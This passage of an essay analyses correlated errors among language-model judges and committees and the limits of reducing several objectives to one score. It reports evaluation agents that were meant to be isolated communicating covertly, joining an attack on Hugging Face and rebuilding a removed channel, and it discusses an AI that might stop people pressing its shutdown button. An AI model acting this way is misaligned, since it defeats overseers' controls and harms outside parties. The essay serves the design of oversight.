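*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of shared errors in language models. It measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. On a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the two models agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

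A common origin explains only part of this. On the second leaderboard, sharing a developer raised a pair's agreement by about 7 percentage points, and sharing an architecture raised it by about 8. On Stanford's, sharing a developer added only 2 points, while two models that were each one standard deviation above average in accuracy agreed about 13 points more often. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed. An organisation that buys from two vendors for safety may therefore be getting two very similar models.

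*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend in 130 models, even though it compared only models from different developers. Its measure of similarity subtracts the agreement that two models would reach by chance, given their accuracy, so the trend is not just due to better models agreeing on right answers. Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge the answers of 39 others. Judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a more accurate Llama model 67%. Kim and colleagues explain that such inflation arises when a judge makes the same mistake as the model it is marking, and so marks the wrong answer as right.

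Better models can still make a pair safer overall, even if their misses are more correlated. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two models each miss 20% of errors and their misses have a correlation of 0.2. Then 7.2% of errors get past both. If their successors each miss 5%, with a correlation of 0.5, only 2.6% get past both. This gain comes from the lower miss rate of each model. The second check adds less than before, catching less than half of the errors the first model misses, down from almost two thirds.

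When deciders are correlated, appealing from one to another can be pointless. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which up to 20 firms each interview the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms decided independently, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Similarly, a patient whom one hospital's system ranks too low could also be ranked too low at the next hospital.

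*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied Kish's formula to nine models from seven families. The models classified the logical relation between 1,000 pairs of sentences, and their answers were compared with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not have raised that figure above about 2.6. The models' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and a predicted 94% for nine independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

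### Copies and mixed committees

Running one model several times is the easiest way to form a committee, but the extra runs catch almost no additional errors. Li and Hai collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on four tasks, such as checking facts and reviewing code. When they sampled the same model repeatedly, the median correlation between its votes was 1.00, and a majority vote of three samples was hardly better than a single sample. The correlation between models from different families averaged about 0.6.

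These are *latent* correlations, which describe the scores presumed to lie behind each yes-or-no vote, and they run higher than correlations between the votes themselves. For deciders who approve half the time, a latent correlation of 0.6 corresponds to about 0.41 between votes, so five of them count as 1.9 under Kish's formula. Li and Hai also derive the error that remains in an endlessly large majority vote. For members with accuracy *p* and latent correlation ρ, it is

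Φ(−Φ⁻¹(*p*) / √ρ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 90% accuracy and a latent correlation of 0.6, the committee would still be wrong 4.9% of the time, about half as often as one member.

Copies are more useful when they do different work. Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan (2026), in *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems*, ask when combining copies of one model yields outputs that a designer could not get from a single copy. They prove that the combination must do at least one of three things:

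- produce something that no single copy is able to produce;
- bring together features that the copies show only separately;
- escape a side effect that limits each copy's output.

In one experiment, GPT-4o-mini listed research papers in response to prompts that could mention only broad subjects. Combining a list on computer science theory with one on economics produced a list with 43% of papers on complexity theory and 47% on macroeconomics. The closest result from a single prompt had 74% on complexity theory and none on macroeconomics. A safety check is more like keeping only what all the copies agree on, which adds nothing in the paper's model if the copies face no limits on their abilities. However, the paper is about which outputs a designer can obtain, and it does not measure whether copies catch one another's mistakes.

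Committees that mix different models usually outperform committees of identical copies. In *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026), two agents with different models and different assigned personas outperformed 16 identical ones. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the errors of mixed committees overlap little enough for voting to help in practice. But in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

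These results conflict less than they seem to, because the favourable studies mostly compare a mixed committee with copies of one model or with its own average member, while the unfavourable ones compare it with its best member. A mixed committee is a reasonable choice when a designer doesn't know in advance which member is best, but a committee of 15 shouldn't be counted as 15 independent opinions.

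When deciders disagree, stopping or asking a person can be more useful than following the majority. On the questions where Kohli's nine judges disagreed, their majority was right only 63% of the time, so those are the cases to send to a person. Knight and Leveson describe two older systems that stopped normal operation when programs disagreed. On the Airbus A310, two separately written programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by too much, leaving the crew with backup procedures. On Swedish railways, signals turned red when two programs disagreed. Neither system had to determine which program was right, but each needed a safe state to fall back on, and neither could detect an error that both programs made.

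### What each kind of difference buys

Using models from different developers mainly protects against one developer shipping a faulty update or secretly training its model to favour somebody, since the other developers' models should be unaffected. It protects much less against honest mistakes by the models. In Kohli's study, each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different companies, and keeping only the best model from each of the seven families lowered the effective number to 1.93. Li and Hai found no clear link between belonging to the same family and sharing errors on bad cases, once they allowed for ability and task.

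**Training data.** Different training data should help more, because a model cannot learn a false belief from text it has never seen. However, none of these experiments isolates the effect, and developers rarely disclose enough about their data for buyers to compare datasets. Kohli calculates that halving the average correlation among the nine judges, from 0.39 to 0.20, would raise their effective votes from 2.2 to 3.5, but leaves open whether specialist training could achieve that. A preliminary analysis by Goel and colleagues suggests that using a different architecture may not be enough.

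**Information.** If deciders learn about a case through different channels, an error in one channel will not mislead all of them. In the hospital, the doctors' board could examine patients' notes while the auditor takes readings directly from the monitors. Deciders can also share mistakes through their instructions. Bishop's work, as summarised in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, identified gaps and ambiguities in the specification as an important source of faults shared by independently written versions of a program. To address this, one team of engineers had two specifications written independently and checked them against each other before any programming began. Another team used three specifications in three languages, but the same person wrote all of them, so a misunderstanding could have passed into every version. However, a decider who sees only part of a case may misjudge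 the whole.

**Incentives.** Two reviewers with different training and different evidence may still approve the same bad release if both lose a bonus when it is late. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want the pay and promotion of the person who challenges a decision not to depend on whether it goes ahead. They would also keep challengers' names out of the public record, so that junior staff can object without being penalised. Separating incentives in this way matters most when someone has noticed the problem and has a reason to keep quiet, and does little against an honest misunderstanding.

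Kohli estimates that ten human annotators would count as 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones, about twice the figure for the nine models. The comparison somewhat favours people, because the answers counted as right were the majority view of the same pool of annotators. Humans also share blind spots, as Knight and Leveson's students did. Still, a person's mistakes probably overlap less with a model's than another model's would, provided the person reaches a view before seeing the model's answer. If five people all consult the same vendor's model, that model becomes the kind of hidden decider an audit should look for.

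### When deciders see one another's answers

Independent judgements can become dependent during the vote. Suppose that the five approvers are each 90% accurate, make errors independently and vote aloud in turn, and that good and bad proposals are equally common. If the first two approve a proposal that the third privately thinks is bad, two favourable judgements against one make the odds 9 to 1 that it is good, so the third has good reason to approve it as well. The fourth and fifth can reason in the same way. Whenever the first two are both wrong about a bad proposal, which happens 1% of the time, all five approve it. With sealed votes, a bad proposal would win unanimous approval only 0.001% of the time.

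AI agents can also converge after exchanging answers. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) uses the term "confabulation consensus" for cases where many agents settle on the same wrong answer with similar reasoning. It attributes this to shared training, shared prompts and the interaction between agents. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) measured the effective size of teams whose agents debate one another. On hard general-knowledge questions, teams of identical agents counted as 1.12 agents and mixed teams as 1.34. On hard arithmetic problems, the figures were 1.79 and 2.25.

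Preventing models from communicating does not remove their existing tendency to agree. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), a study of trading signals, found that models that answered separately and never communicated still agreed with one another. Sealing the votes is still worthwhile because it takes little effort and removes one cause of agreement. The hospital's bodies could each record a judgement and a reason before they meet, then vote again after discussion. The auditor could compare the two rounds to see how often people changed their votes and whose position they moved towards.

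Sealed votes work only if the deciders can't communicate with one another. In July 2026, OpenAI was running a security evaluation with tens of thousands of AI agents that it meant to isolate from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had communicated, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 later joined an attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents that had been in contact with the group for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% took part.

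Agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. According to METR, they joined because they expected it to help the group and were generally inclined to help their peers. Some risked failing their own task to gain information for the others, so scoring each agent separately did not guarantee separate incentives. The 90% figure is an imperfect measure of conformity because the agents ran on only a few models, many had similar tasks, and some might have acted alike without any contact. METR also relied heavily on AI tools to sort the records, so its counts are approximate.

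The incident is strong evidence that a design document cannot establish independence. Rosenbacke and colleagues, citing a UN-mandated scientific panel, report that after OpenAI removed the agents' means of communication, the agents created a new one within days of evaluations restarting. Anyone who relies on isolated agents therefore has to keep checking whether they are communicating.

### The case for diverse teams of AI agents

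*The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (Singer and Garzino Demo, 2026) argues that diverse groups of AI agents are more likely to make deep discoveries than one superintelligent agent. It gives three reasons. Agents with different methods search more of the possible solutions, and they are slower to settle on a promising but wrong answer. Some of them can also be cautious while others speculate, and it is hard for one agent to do both.

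Singer and Garzino Demo's best example of the second reason is the cause of stomach ulcers. For decades researchers disagreed over whether the cause was excess acid or a bacterial infection. An influential study in 1954 seemed to rule out bacteria, and most of the field moved on. A few researchers kept working on the bacterial explanation, and in 1984 Barry Marshall and Robin Warren published decisive evidence for it. In a more uniform field, everyone might have abandoned it. They add that groups should be only loosely connected, because tightly connected ones amplify their earliest results.

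The argument depends on agents that approach a problem differently, and the error studies suggest that today's models are less different than their separate brands imply. The argument also applies better to finding answers than to approving actions. A research team needs only one member to find the answer, provided that the others can check it. On the Colombian legal questions, at least one of the 15 models was right 98.4% of the time, but the majority vote could not identify which one. Approving an AI system's actions often presents the same problem, because there is no quick way to prove who is right.

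A capable team can also use its abilities against its overseers. METR judged that OpenAI's agents together reached milestones that even long-running agents of similar ability probably would not have reached alone. The agents gained the benefit that Singer and Garzino Demo describe, but used it to cheat an evaluation. An organisation that wants diverse agents for research should therefore keep them apart from any agents that check the research.

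### Testing for dependence

Planting bogus requests can show whether a second approver merely follows the first. The same method can measure dependence across a whole group.

1. Have someone outside the group plant known errors among ordinary cases. Li and Hai, for example, used maths solutions with one altered calculation and programs with a change that made them fail an official test. Include errors in any source that the deciders share, such as a summary that all of them read.
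2. Let each decider judge the cases separately, and record who misses which errors. Remove the errors before anyone acts on them.
3. For each pair, multiply the two miss rates to get the share of errors that both would miss if they were independent. Compare this with the share that both did miss.
4. Convert the difference into a correlation. If the miss rates are *a* and *b* and the joint rate is *j*, it is (*j* − *ab*) / √(*a*(1 − *a*)*b*(1 − *b*)). Put the average over all pairs into Kish's formula.
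5. Repeat the test with new errors while the deciders communicate as they normally would.

Suppose the hospital plants 200 errors, and the doctors' board and the auditor each miss 20. If their misses were independent, we would expect them to have two in common. If they have nine in common, the correlation is 0.39, about the same as between Kohli's models, and an overlap that large would occur by chance in fewer than one in 10,000 tests. Five bodies with that correlation would be equivalent to about two independent bodies.

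The bodies may miss the same errors only because those errors are harder to spot. The cause does not affect safety, since the errors get through either way, but it does affect the remedy. If most joint misses involve the shared summary, at least one body should work from the original records. If they involve difficult medical questions, the group needs a specialist. Adding a sixth body that reads the same summary would help with neither problem.

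The results can also guide the choice of threshold. Li and Hai estimated error rates and correlations from half of their cases, chose a threshold for each committee, and tested it on the other half. Majority voting gave an average loss of 60.3 on their scale. Choosing the threshold by how serious each kind of mistake is, while still assuming independence, cut the loss to 52.5. Taking the correlations into account as well changed the chosen threshold in 41% of cases but cut the loss only to 50.8. A hospital that has not yet compared how serious its different mistakes are should do so before trying to account for correlations.

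A test like this can reveal dependence but cannot rule it out. Even if the deciders jointly missed none of the 200 planted errors, their true rate of joint misses could still be as high as about 1.5%. The test also covers only the kinds of error that the tester thought of. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that at the extremely low failure rates life-critical software requires, no experiment can justify assuming that separately written versions fail independently. Two independent deciders who each miss one error in a thousand would both miss only one in a million, and a tester would need to plant millions of errors to confirm that rate.

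## Why some objectives cannot be reduced to one score

Five independent bodies can still have little to decide if someone has already merged their objectives into one number. When the hospital's decision-making bodies compared two winter plans, they agreed on every score, but which plan came out higher overall depended on the weights given to lives, access and cost. There are good reasons to doubt that correct weights always exist, although a designer might argue that the bodies only have to find them. However, these reasons do less to prevent central control than one might hope.

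### Values and options

Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, distinguishes two ideas that writers often treat as one. Values are incommensurable when they lack a common scale, whereas options are incomparable when no positive relation, such as "better than" or "equally good", holds between them. Comparisons must also be made in some respect, so two careers may be incomparable in well-being even though one clearly offers more financial security.

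Options can be comparable even when they involve incommensurable values, meaning values that share no common unit. Lives and journey times share no unit, but a plan that saves a hundred more patients a year and adds a minute to each journey is plainly better than one that does neither. People can see this without an exchange rate between minutes and lives, so the lack of a common unit makes comparison difficult only in closer cases. Usage of these terms varies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, for instance, calls options "incommensurable" when neither is better and they are not equally good.

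### The small-improvement argument

Suppose the hospital's five bodies have studied both winter plans thoroughly and judge that neither is better for the region. They might conclude that the plans are equally good and toss a coin. The small-improvement argument tests that conclusion. The philosopher Joseph Raz applied it to a choice between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist, and it works the same way for the hospital:

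1. Pooling the beds in the city is neither better nor worse than keeping them in the towns.
2. Pooling them and running a free bus for relatives is better than pooling them without the bus.
3. Pooling with the bus is still not better than keeping the beds in the towns.
4. If the two original plans were equally good, anything better than one would also be better than the other, so adding the bus would settle the matter.
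5. The bus does not settle it, so the original plans are not equally good either.

Some philosophers reply that one plan is better but the bodies do not know which. Others, including John Broome, think "better" is vague, so it may be indeterminate which plan is better, just as there may be no fact about whether a man with thinning hair is bald. Broome's main argument for this view relies on a principle about comparisons, and several philosophers have offered counterexamples to that principle.

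Chang thinks the plans could be *on a par*, a fourth relation beside better, worse and equally good. She compares Mozart with Michelangelo for creativity. Neither seems more creative, and they do not seem exactly equal. She then imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the last, from Michelangelo to someone plainly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with that last sculptor. Chang holds that a small difference of one kind cannot turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so Mozart must be comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that "comparable" is vague. The argument may then fail in the same way as the puzzle in which removing a single grain never seems to stop a heap from being a heap.

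The dispute affects whether the bodies should consider paying for more research. If one plan is better and they don't know which, research might reveal it. If the plans are on a par or the comparison is vague, further study of bed numbers won't help, and somebody has to make a choice that the evidence does not determine. The bodies may not be able to tell which situation they are in.

### What replaces a single utility function

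Economists have worked out exactly when one number can represent a set of preferences. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that a single utility function will do, with the chooser maximising its expected value, if preferences over risky options meet four conditions:

- **Completeness:** for any two options, the chooser prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** a chooser who ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, also ranks A at least as high as C.
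- **Independence:** mixing two options with the same chance of a third does not change their order.
- **Continuity:** tiny changes in the probabilities do not cause sudden reversals.

Plans that pass the small-improvement test violate completeness. Von Neumann and Morgenstern conceded that people might be unable to rank every pair and suggested that a "many-dimensional vector concept of utility" could handle this, but did not develop it. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, built a theory without the assumption. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, later proved that if the other conditions hold, with continuity in a slightly stronger form, a set of utility functions can take the place of one. The chooser ranks option *p* at least as high as option *q* if and only if

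E_p(u) ≥ E_q(u) for every function u in the set,

where E_p(u) is the expected value of u under *p*. All the functions must agree before one option ranks above another. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2014), in *Harsanyi's aggregation theorem with incomplete preferences*, note that the set can shrink to a single function exactly when the preferences are complete.

To apply this to the hospital's figures, suppose the bodies consider two weightings of lives, access and cost reasonable and cannot choose between them. Each weighting is one function in the set.

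| Plan | Weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | Weights 0.6, 0.1, 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Pool the beds in the city | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| Pool them and save slightly more lives (0.92, up from 0.90) | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Keep beds in the towns | 0.77 | 0.72 |

These comparisons follow the pattern of the small-improvement argument. The improved version of pooling scores higher than the original on both weightings, so it ranks higher. Neither version scores higher than the town plan on both, so each remains unranked against it.

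Simpler substitutes lose part of that pattern. For example, an engineer might give each plan a range of values, such as 0.73 to 0.82 for pooling and 0.74 to 0.83 for the improved version. Because the ranges overlap, they do not show that the improved version is better on every acceptable weighting. Chang's *Parity, interval value, and choice* argues more generally that ranges cannot represent parity.

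Averaging the two weightings gives pooling a score of 0.775 and the town plan 0.745. Economists call this average an Aumann utility. It preserves every ranking the bodies had, but it also ranks pairs they had left open. A 2002 version of Dubra and colleagues' paper, under the pseudonym Manolo, points out that nobody can recover the original preferences from such a function. Anyone who saw only the averages would think the bodies preferred pooling the beds.

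### Weights are decisions

A weighted sum can also rule out a reasonable option before anyone considers it. Suppose three plans score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on two objectives. With weight *w* on the first objective and 1 − *w* on the second, their totals are

10*w*, 10(1 − *w*) and 4.

The larger of the first two totals is never below 5, so (4, 4) cannot win under any weights. A compromise at (6, 6) would win for any *w* between 0.4 and 0.6. A designer who tries every weight may therefore believe the search has covered every reasonable plan, even though one of them could never have won.

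A rule that maximises the lowest score does select (4, 4), because its lowest score is 4 and the other options' lowest scores are 0. The lowest score is itself a single number, so this example shows a limit of weighted sums, not of every possible score. Incomplete preferences are a deeper problem, because any single score must either rank one option above the other or treat them as equal.

Defenders of weighted sums have a good reply to the example. Tossing a coin between (10, 0) and (0, 10) gives each objective an expected score of 5, compared with 4 under the compromise. If the hospital faces the same choice every week, it can alternate between the extremes and do better on both objectives than by compromising each time. The reply is much less convincing for a single irreversible decision, because the coin toss leaves one objective with a score of 0.

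Protecting the worst-served objective also requires a judgement about scales. The rule treats a 4 on lives as equivalent to a 4 on access. If the access scale started at 20, the same three plans would score (10, 20), (0, 30) and (4, 24), and the rule would pick the first. Whoever defines the scales can therefore influence the result without setting any weights.

Engineers make many trade-offs between objectives without presenting them as ethical decisions. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* reports that they tune the weights in self-driving cars through test scenarios, and that nobody claims the results are a defensible ethical judgement about how to distribute risk. Its other example is a study of how far a donated liver should travel. Wider sharing gives the sickest patients a fairer chance but adds transport time. The researchers simulated hundreds of policies, such as ranking patients by medical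 urgency minus a penalty for distance. Each policy ranks patients automatically, but the researchers did not use a formula to choose among the policies. They discarded any policy that did worse than another on every measure and left policymakers to choose among the rest, knowing how many deaths and how much regional inequality came with each.

A weight can be useful without being the true exchange rate between two objectives. Aristotle denied that money could measure every value but thought it might serve well enough for practical purposes. A hospital can reasonably use weights in the same way, provided it knows who chose them and can change them.

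### Objectives as voters

A designer might try to avoid weights by letting each objective rank the plans and combining the rankings, as an election combines ballots. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with at least three options and a finite number of voters, no rule for combining rankings meets all of these conditions:

- It produces a complete and transitive ranking, whatever rankings the voters submit.
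- If every voter ranks one option above another, so does the rule.
- Its ranking of any two options depends only on how the voters rank those two.
- No single voter's preferences always prevail.

Each condition also applies when objectives take the place of voters. If the fourth fails, one objective decides the ranking, and the others matter only when options tie on it. If the third fails, whoever draws up the list of options gains power over the result. Suppose the hospital gives each plan points for its place in the rankings by lives, access and cost. Pooling beats the town plan on lives and cost, so with only these two plans it wins by two points to one. Now someone adds two plans that are worse than the town plan on all three objectives but better than pooling on access. With 3 points for first place, then 2, 1 and 0, pooling gets 3 + 0 + 3 = 6 points and the town plan gets 2 + 3 + 2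 = 7, so the town plan now wins.

Giving up completeness allows the other conditions to hold. The rule could rank one plan above another only when the first does no worse on any objective, which gives every objective a veto. The economist John Weymark later proved that any incomplete rule that meets Arrow's other conditions similarly lets some group of voters settle any question on which they all agree, and gives each member of that group a veto.

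Arrow's theorem does not rule out combining objectives. A hospital with three fixed objectives may never encounter the combinations of rankings that cause trouble. The theorem also applies only to rankings, which contain less information than scores. John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that if each person's preferences and society's preferences can each be represented by a utility function, and society prefers whatever everyone prefers, then society's utility must be a weighted sum of the individual utilities. Applied to objectives, this is the best argument for a weighted sum. A rule that picks (4, 4) over the coin toss chooses an option with a lower expected score on every objective.

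Harsanyi's theorem does not determine the weights, however, and it assumes that society's preferences are complete. Danan and colleagues removed that assumption and found that society's preferences then correspond to a set of weighted sums, all of which must agree before one option ranks above another. They also show that society's preferences can be complete even when every member's are incomplete. Whoever combines the members' views can therefore add rankings that no member supplied.

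### Who fills the gap

If the objectives don't rank either of two plans above the other, whoever combines the objectives has discretion, because they could choose either plan without making a mistake. It therefore matters far more who chooses between the winter plans than who adds up a restaurant bill, since anyone competent gets the same total.

The bodies can narrow this discretion without agreeing on exact weights. Suppose they agree only that lives should carry at least half the total weight. The town plan then wins whenever access carries more than 25%, and pooling wins whenever access carries less than about 17%. Between these limits, the result depends on the weight given to cost. The bodies can therefore stop arguing about most possible weightings and concentrate on the weight for access. Economists have also begun to measure how much a set of preferences leaves undecided, for example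 in *Comparative Incompleteness* (Karni and Vierø, 2022).

A sole ruler can keep control even when objectives are incommensurable, because ruling does not require computing a right answer. If no ranking is correct, nobody can prove that the ruler's choice was wrong, so the ruler may have more freedom than under a formula. A published formula at least lets outsiders recompute the result and catch a decision that breaks it. The formula limits the people who make daily decisions, but it gives lasting power to its author. Without a formula, that power passes to whoever makes each decision.

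Separate objectives therefore protect against central control only if separate parties look after them and no party can combine them on its own. The hospital's rule for changing the ranking meets both conditions. The bodies have something real to negotiate about because the objectives are incommensurable, but this does not give them the power to insist on negotiating.

### What choices reveal

Many economists would object that every choice reveals a trade-off. If the authority refuses to spend £2 million on a measure that would save one life, it has implicitly valued that life at less than £2 million. If it doesn't write down the value it uses, its hospitals may also apply different ones. Suppose one hospital spends £2 million for each life it saves, while another refuses measures that would each save a life for £200,000. Moving £2 million from the first to the second would save ten people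 instead of one.

The example is convincing, and it supports using fixed exchange rates for large numbers of similar decisions. But it shows only that some combinations of choices are wasteful. Many different rates would avoid the waste, and the example gives no basis for choosing among them.

A single choice does not prove that the chooser prefers the chosen option. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* describes a shopper who takes three apples and four oranges when five apples and two oranges cost the same. An economist can infer that the shopper prefers the chosen basket only by assuming that the shopper's preferences are complete. If they may be incomplete, the choice shows only that the chosen basket was not worse. Similarly, a region that keeps its town beds one winter and pools them the next has not necessarily contradicted itself.

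Choosing may also create a new reason. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises Chang's account, people who face options on a par can commit to one of them, and the commitment then gives them a reason to stay with it. A region that keeps its town beds might train local staff and come to see itself as a place that looks after its villages. An observer could later infer correctly that the region gives access a high weight, but would be wrong to think that this weight had determined the original choice.

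### Can incomplete preferences last?

Another objection is that people with incomplete preferences can be exploited. Suppose someone who cannot rank music against law gives up a musical career for a legal one, and then gives that up for a musical career slightly worse than the first. At each swap, they don't consider the new career worse than the one they are giving up. They then pay to return to the first musical career, which they prefer to the second, and so end up where they started with less money.

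*Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) answered this objection by treating an agent with incomplete preferences as a committee that must agree unanimously to any change. For example, if one member prefers pepperoni on a pizza and the other prefers mushrooms, they will not swap either topping for the other, so no series of trades can lead them back to where they started. Wentworth showed that such a committee can represent any preferences without cycles. It is also a fair model of several decision-makers who each hold a veto.

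Four years later, Wentworth changed his mind. *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) argues that a committee whose members each hold a veto misses gains they could get by trading vetoes. In the paper's example, John and David share a pizza and receive random offers to replace the topping.

| Topping | Value to John | Value to David |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
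| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any move from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any move from anchovy to pepperoni. They can do better by signing a contract in advance, in which John promises to allow the first move and David promises to allow the second. To make the deal fair, they let chance determine whether each promise takes effect, with probabilities that leave anchovy as common as before. They then get pepperoni more often and mushroom less often, which benefits both.

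Wentworth and Lorell argue that members will keep making such contracts until the committee acts as a single utility maximiser. They list several weaknesses in the argument. It requires members to have similar beliefs about future offers, and the simple version has them plan ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. Bargaining can also break down.

Under shared control, deciders with vetoes have a reason to trade them, and enough trades could turn the five bodies into one bloc with fixed priorities. Those priorities would at least come from a bargain among all five rather than a formula the vendor imposed, but the bargain would serve only those who took part. Patients in a town with no representative might lose from it. An auditor should therefore ask about standing agreements between deciders as well as their votes.

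Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, argues that incomplete preferences need not lead to losses. The committee in the pizza example loses because it considers one offer at a time. Suppose an agent holds A, can swap it for B, and can then swap B for A+, which is better than A. The agent cannot rank B against A or A+. If it looks ahead, it compares the plans that end with A, B and A+. It rejects the plan that ends with A, because A+ is better, and may choose either of the others. Under Petersen's rule, the agent also never accepts anything worse than an option it could have had earlier. He proves that an agent that follows the rule avoids foreseeable losses, even under uncertainty, without having to complete its preferences.

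Petersen also finds that the rule does not gradually complete the agent's preferences if no new options appear. If unforeseen options do appear, the agent may have to treat some unranked pairs as ranked, but he proves that at least one option remains open from each group of options that the agent can compare with one another.

Wentworth replied that this moves the problem to the beginning, because once the agent has picked a plan, it behaves as if its preferences were complete. The reply matters because Petersen was supporting Elliott Thornley's proposal to use incomplete preferences to make AI systems willing to shut down. An agent that had arbitrarily picked a plan in which nobody presses the shutdown button might then work to stop anyone from pressing it. Petersen answered that what matters is which plans the agent regarded as permissible at the start.

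Petersen has the stronger argument about exploitation, since his agent avoids the losses without a utility function. Wentworth's point is more important for control. A system that cannot rank two plans may still choose one arbitrarily and carry it out efficiently, and the people it affects would have no more say than if it had maximised a score. They gain a say only if the system has to let them choose between the plans and they can still stop it afterwards.

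Risk creates a further puzzle, even without exploitation. Suppose a fair coin determines what two plans deliver. On heads, plan X delivers a slightly improved A and plan Y delivers the ordinary B. On tails, X delivers a slightly improved B and Y delivers the ordinary A. The two results are unranked however the coin lands. Yet X gives an even chance of the improved A or the improved B, while Y gives the same chance of the ordinary versions, so X has higher expected utility under every utility function in the set. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* argues that a rational chooser must prefer X. If that is right, a committee that judges each possible result separately can miss an improvement that all its members would endorse.

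### Is one reward enough?

A similar dispute concerns how to train AI. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to obtain as much reward as possible, and the reward is usually a single number. In 2021 David Silver and three colleagues at DeepMind argued that maximising such a reward in a rich enough environment could produce all the abilities associated with intelligence. They thought this would work even with multiple objectives, because the reward can be a weighted combination of them.

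Peter Vamplew and co-authors replied that a single numerical reward is not enough. A system that receives a separate reward for each objective can learn about several trade-offs at once and switch between them when its users' priorities change, whereas one trained on a fixed sum of those rewards may have to start learning again. They also argued that relying on a single reward poses an unacceptable risk of unsafe or unethical behaviour, even if it produces intelligence.

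In 2021 David Abel and colleagues proved that some tasks have no suitable reward of the usual kind, which depends only on the current situation and action. Suppose a hospital wants two wards to use the same protocol, either A or B, and an AI chooses for one ward and then the other. Each choice earns a reward that depends only on the ward and the protocol. The combined total for AA and BB equals the combined total for AB and BA, because both contain the same four rewards. The two matching plans therefore cannot both score higher than both mixed ones. The designer can solve this by letting the second reward depend on the first choice, but the system must then keep a record of that choice.

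Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate showed in 2023 that rewards of the usual kind cannot express most tasks with several objectives, including the task of protecting whichever objective is worst served. In the same year, Michael Bowling and colleagues identified the five conditions under which a single reward can express a goal. Four are the conditions for a single utility function, and the fifth is about how preferences treat time. One of those four is completeness, so anyone who accepts the small-improvement argument has a reason to deny that one reward can express every human goal.

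The two sides were partly answering different questions. Systems trained on a single reward have become very capable, which supports Silver and his colleagues' view of how to produce ability. Vamplew's main concern was whether the reward captures what the people affected want, and a system's capability does not show that it does.

### Why more objectives may not be safer

Giving a system several objectives does not make it safe. The objectives might all omit the same thing, such as patients' privacy, and a system that pursued them hard enough would sacrifice it. Adding objectives can also weaken the limits on what the system may do. Suppose the system may choose any plan that no other plan beats on every objective. If scores are random and independent, the chance that one of two given plans beats the other on every objective is 1/2^(*m* − 1), where *m* is the number of objectives. This is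 25% for three objectives and about 0.2% for ten. With ten, almost every plan would be allowed, so whoever chose among them would have nearly complete discretion.

The computer scientist Peter Eckersley nevertheless argued that systems that make high-stakes decisions about people's lives should not have an objective function in the strict mathematical sense. He relied on theorems from population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes for different groups of people. These theorems appear to show that every complete ranking of such outcomes violates some strong moral conviction. He proposed giving a system partly ordered preferences, or a set of complete rankings with a probability for each, and proved how much uncertainty the theorems require. The proposal could make a system less confident when its objectives conflict, but Eckersley offered only conjectures about whether it would also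 prevent severe accidents.

To benefit from such uncertainty, a system would have to identify which choices are hard. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* quotes Chang as saying that "current technological design makes no room for hard choices". A system that maximises a weighted sum always finds a winner or an exact tie, so it does not identify hard choices. A system that lists every plan that no other plan beats on all objectives does not separate hard choices from easy ones. Its list could include a plan that saves a hundred more patients and another that saves a minute on each journey, because each is better on one objective, even though the choice between them is easy. If the hospital's system referred every such pair to the doctors' board, the board would receive a few hard choices among many easy ones.

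## Keeping several objectives apart in a working system

A hospital that wants to treat lives, access and cost as separate objectives still needs a system that allocates beds. Engineers can build one without combining the objectives into a weighted score, but every method settles part of the conflict between them in advance. Details that nobody thinks of as policy can also end up combining the objectives into a single score.

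### Five methods, two winter plans

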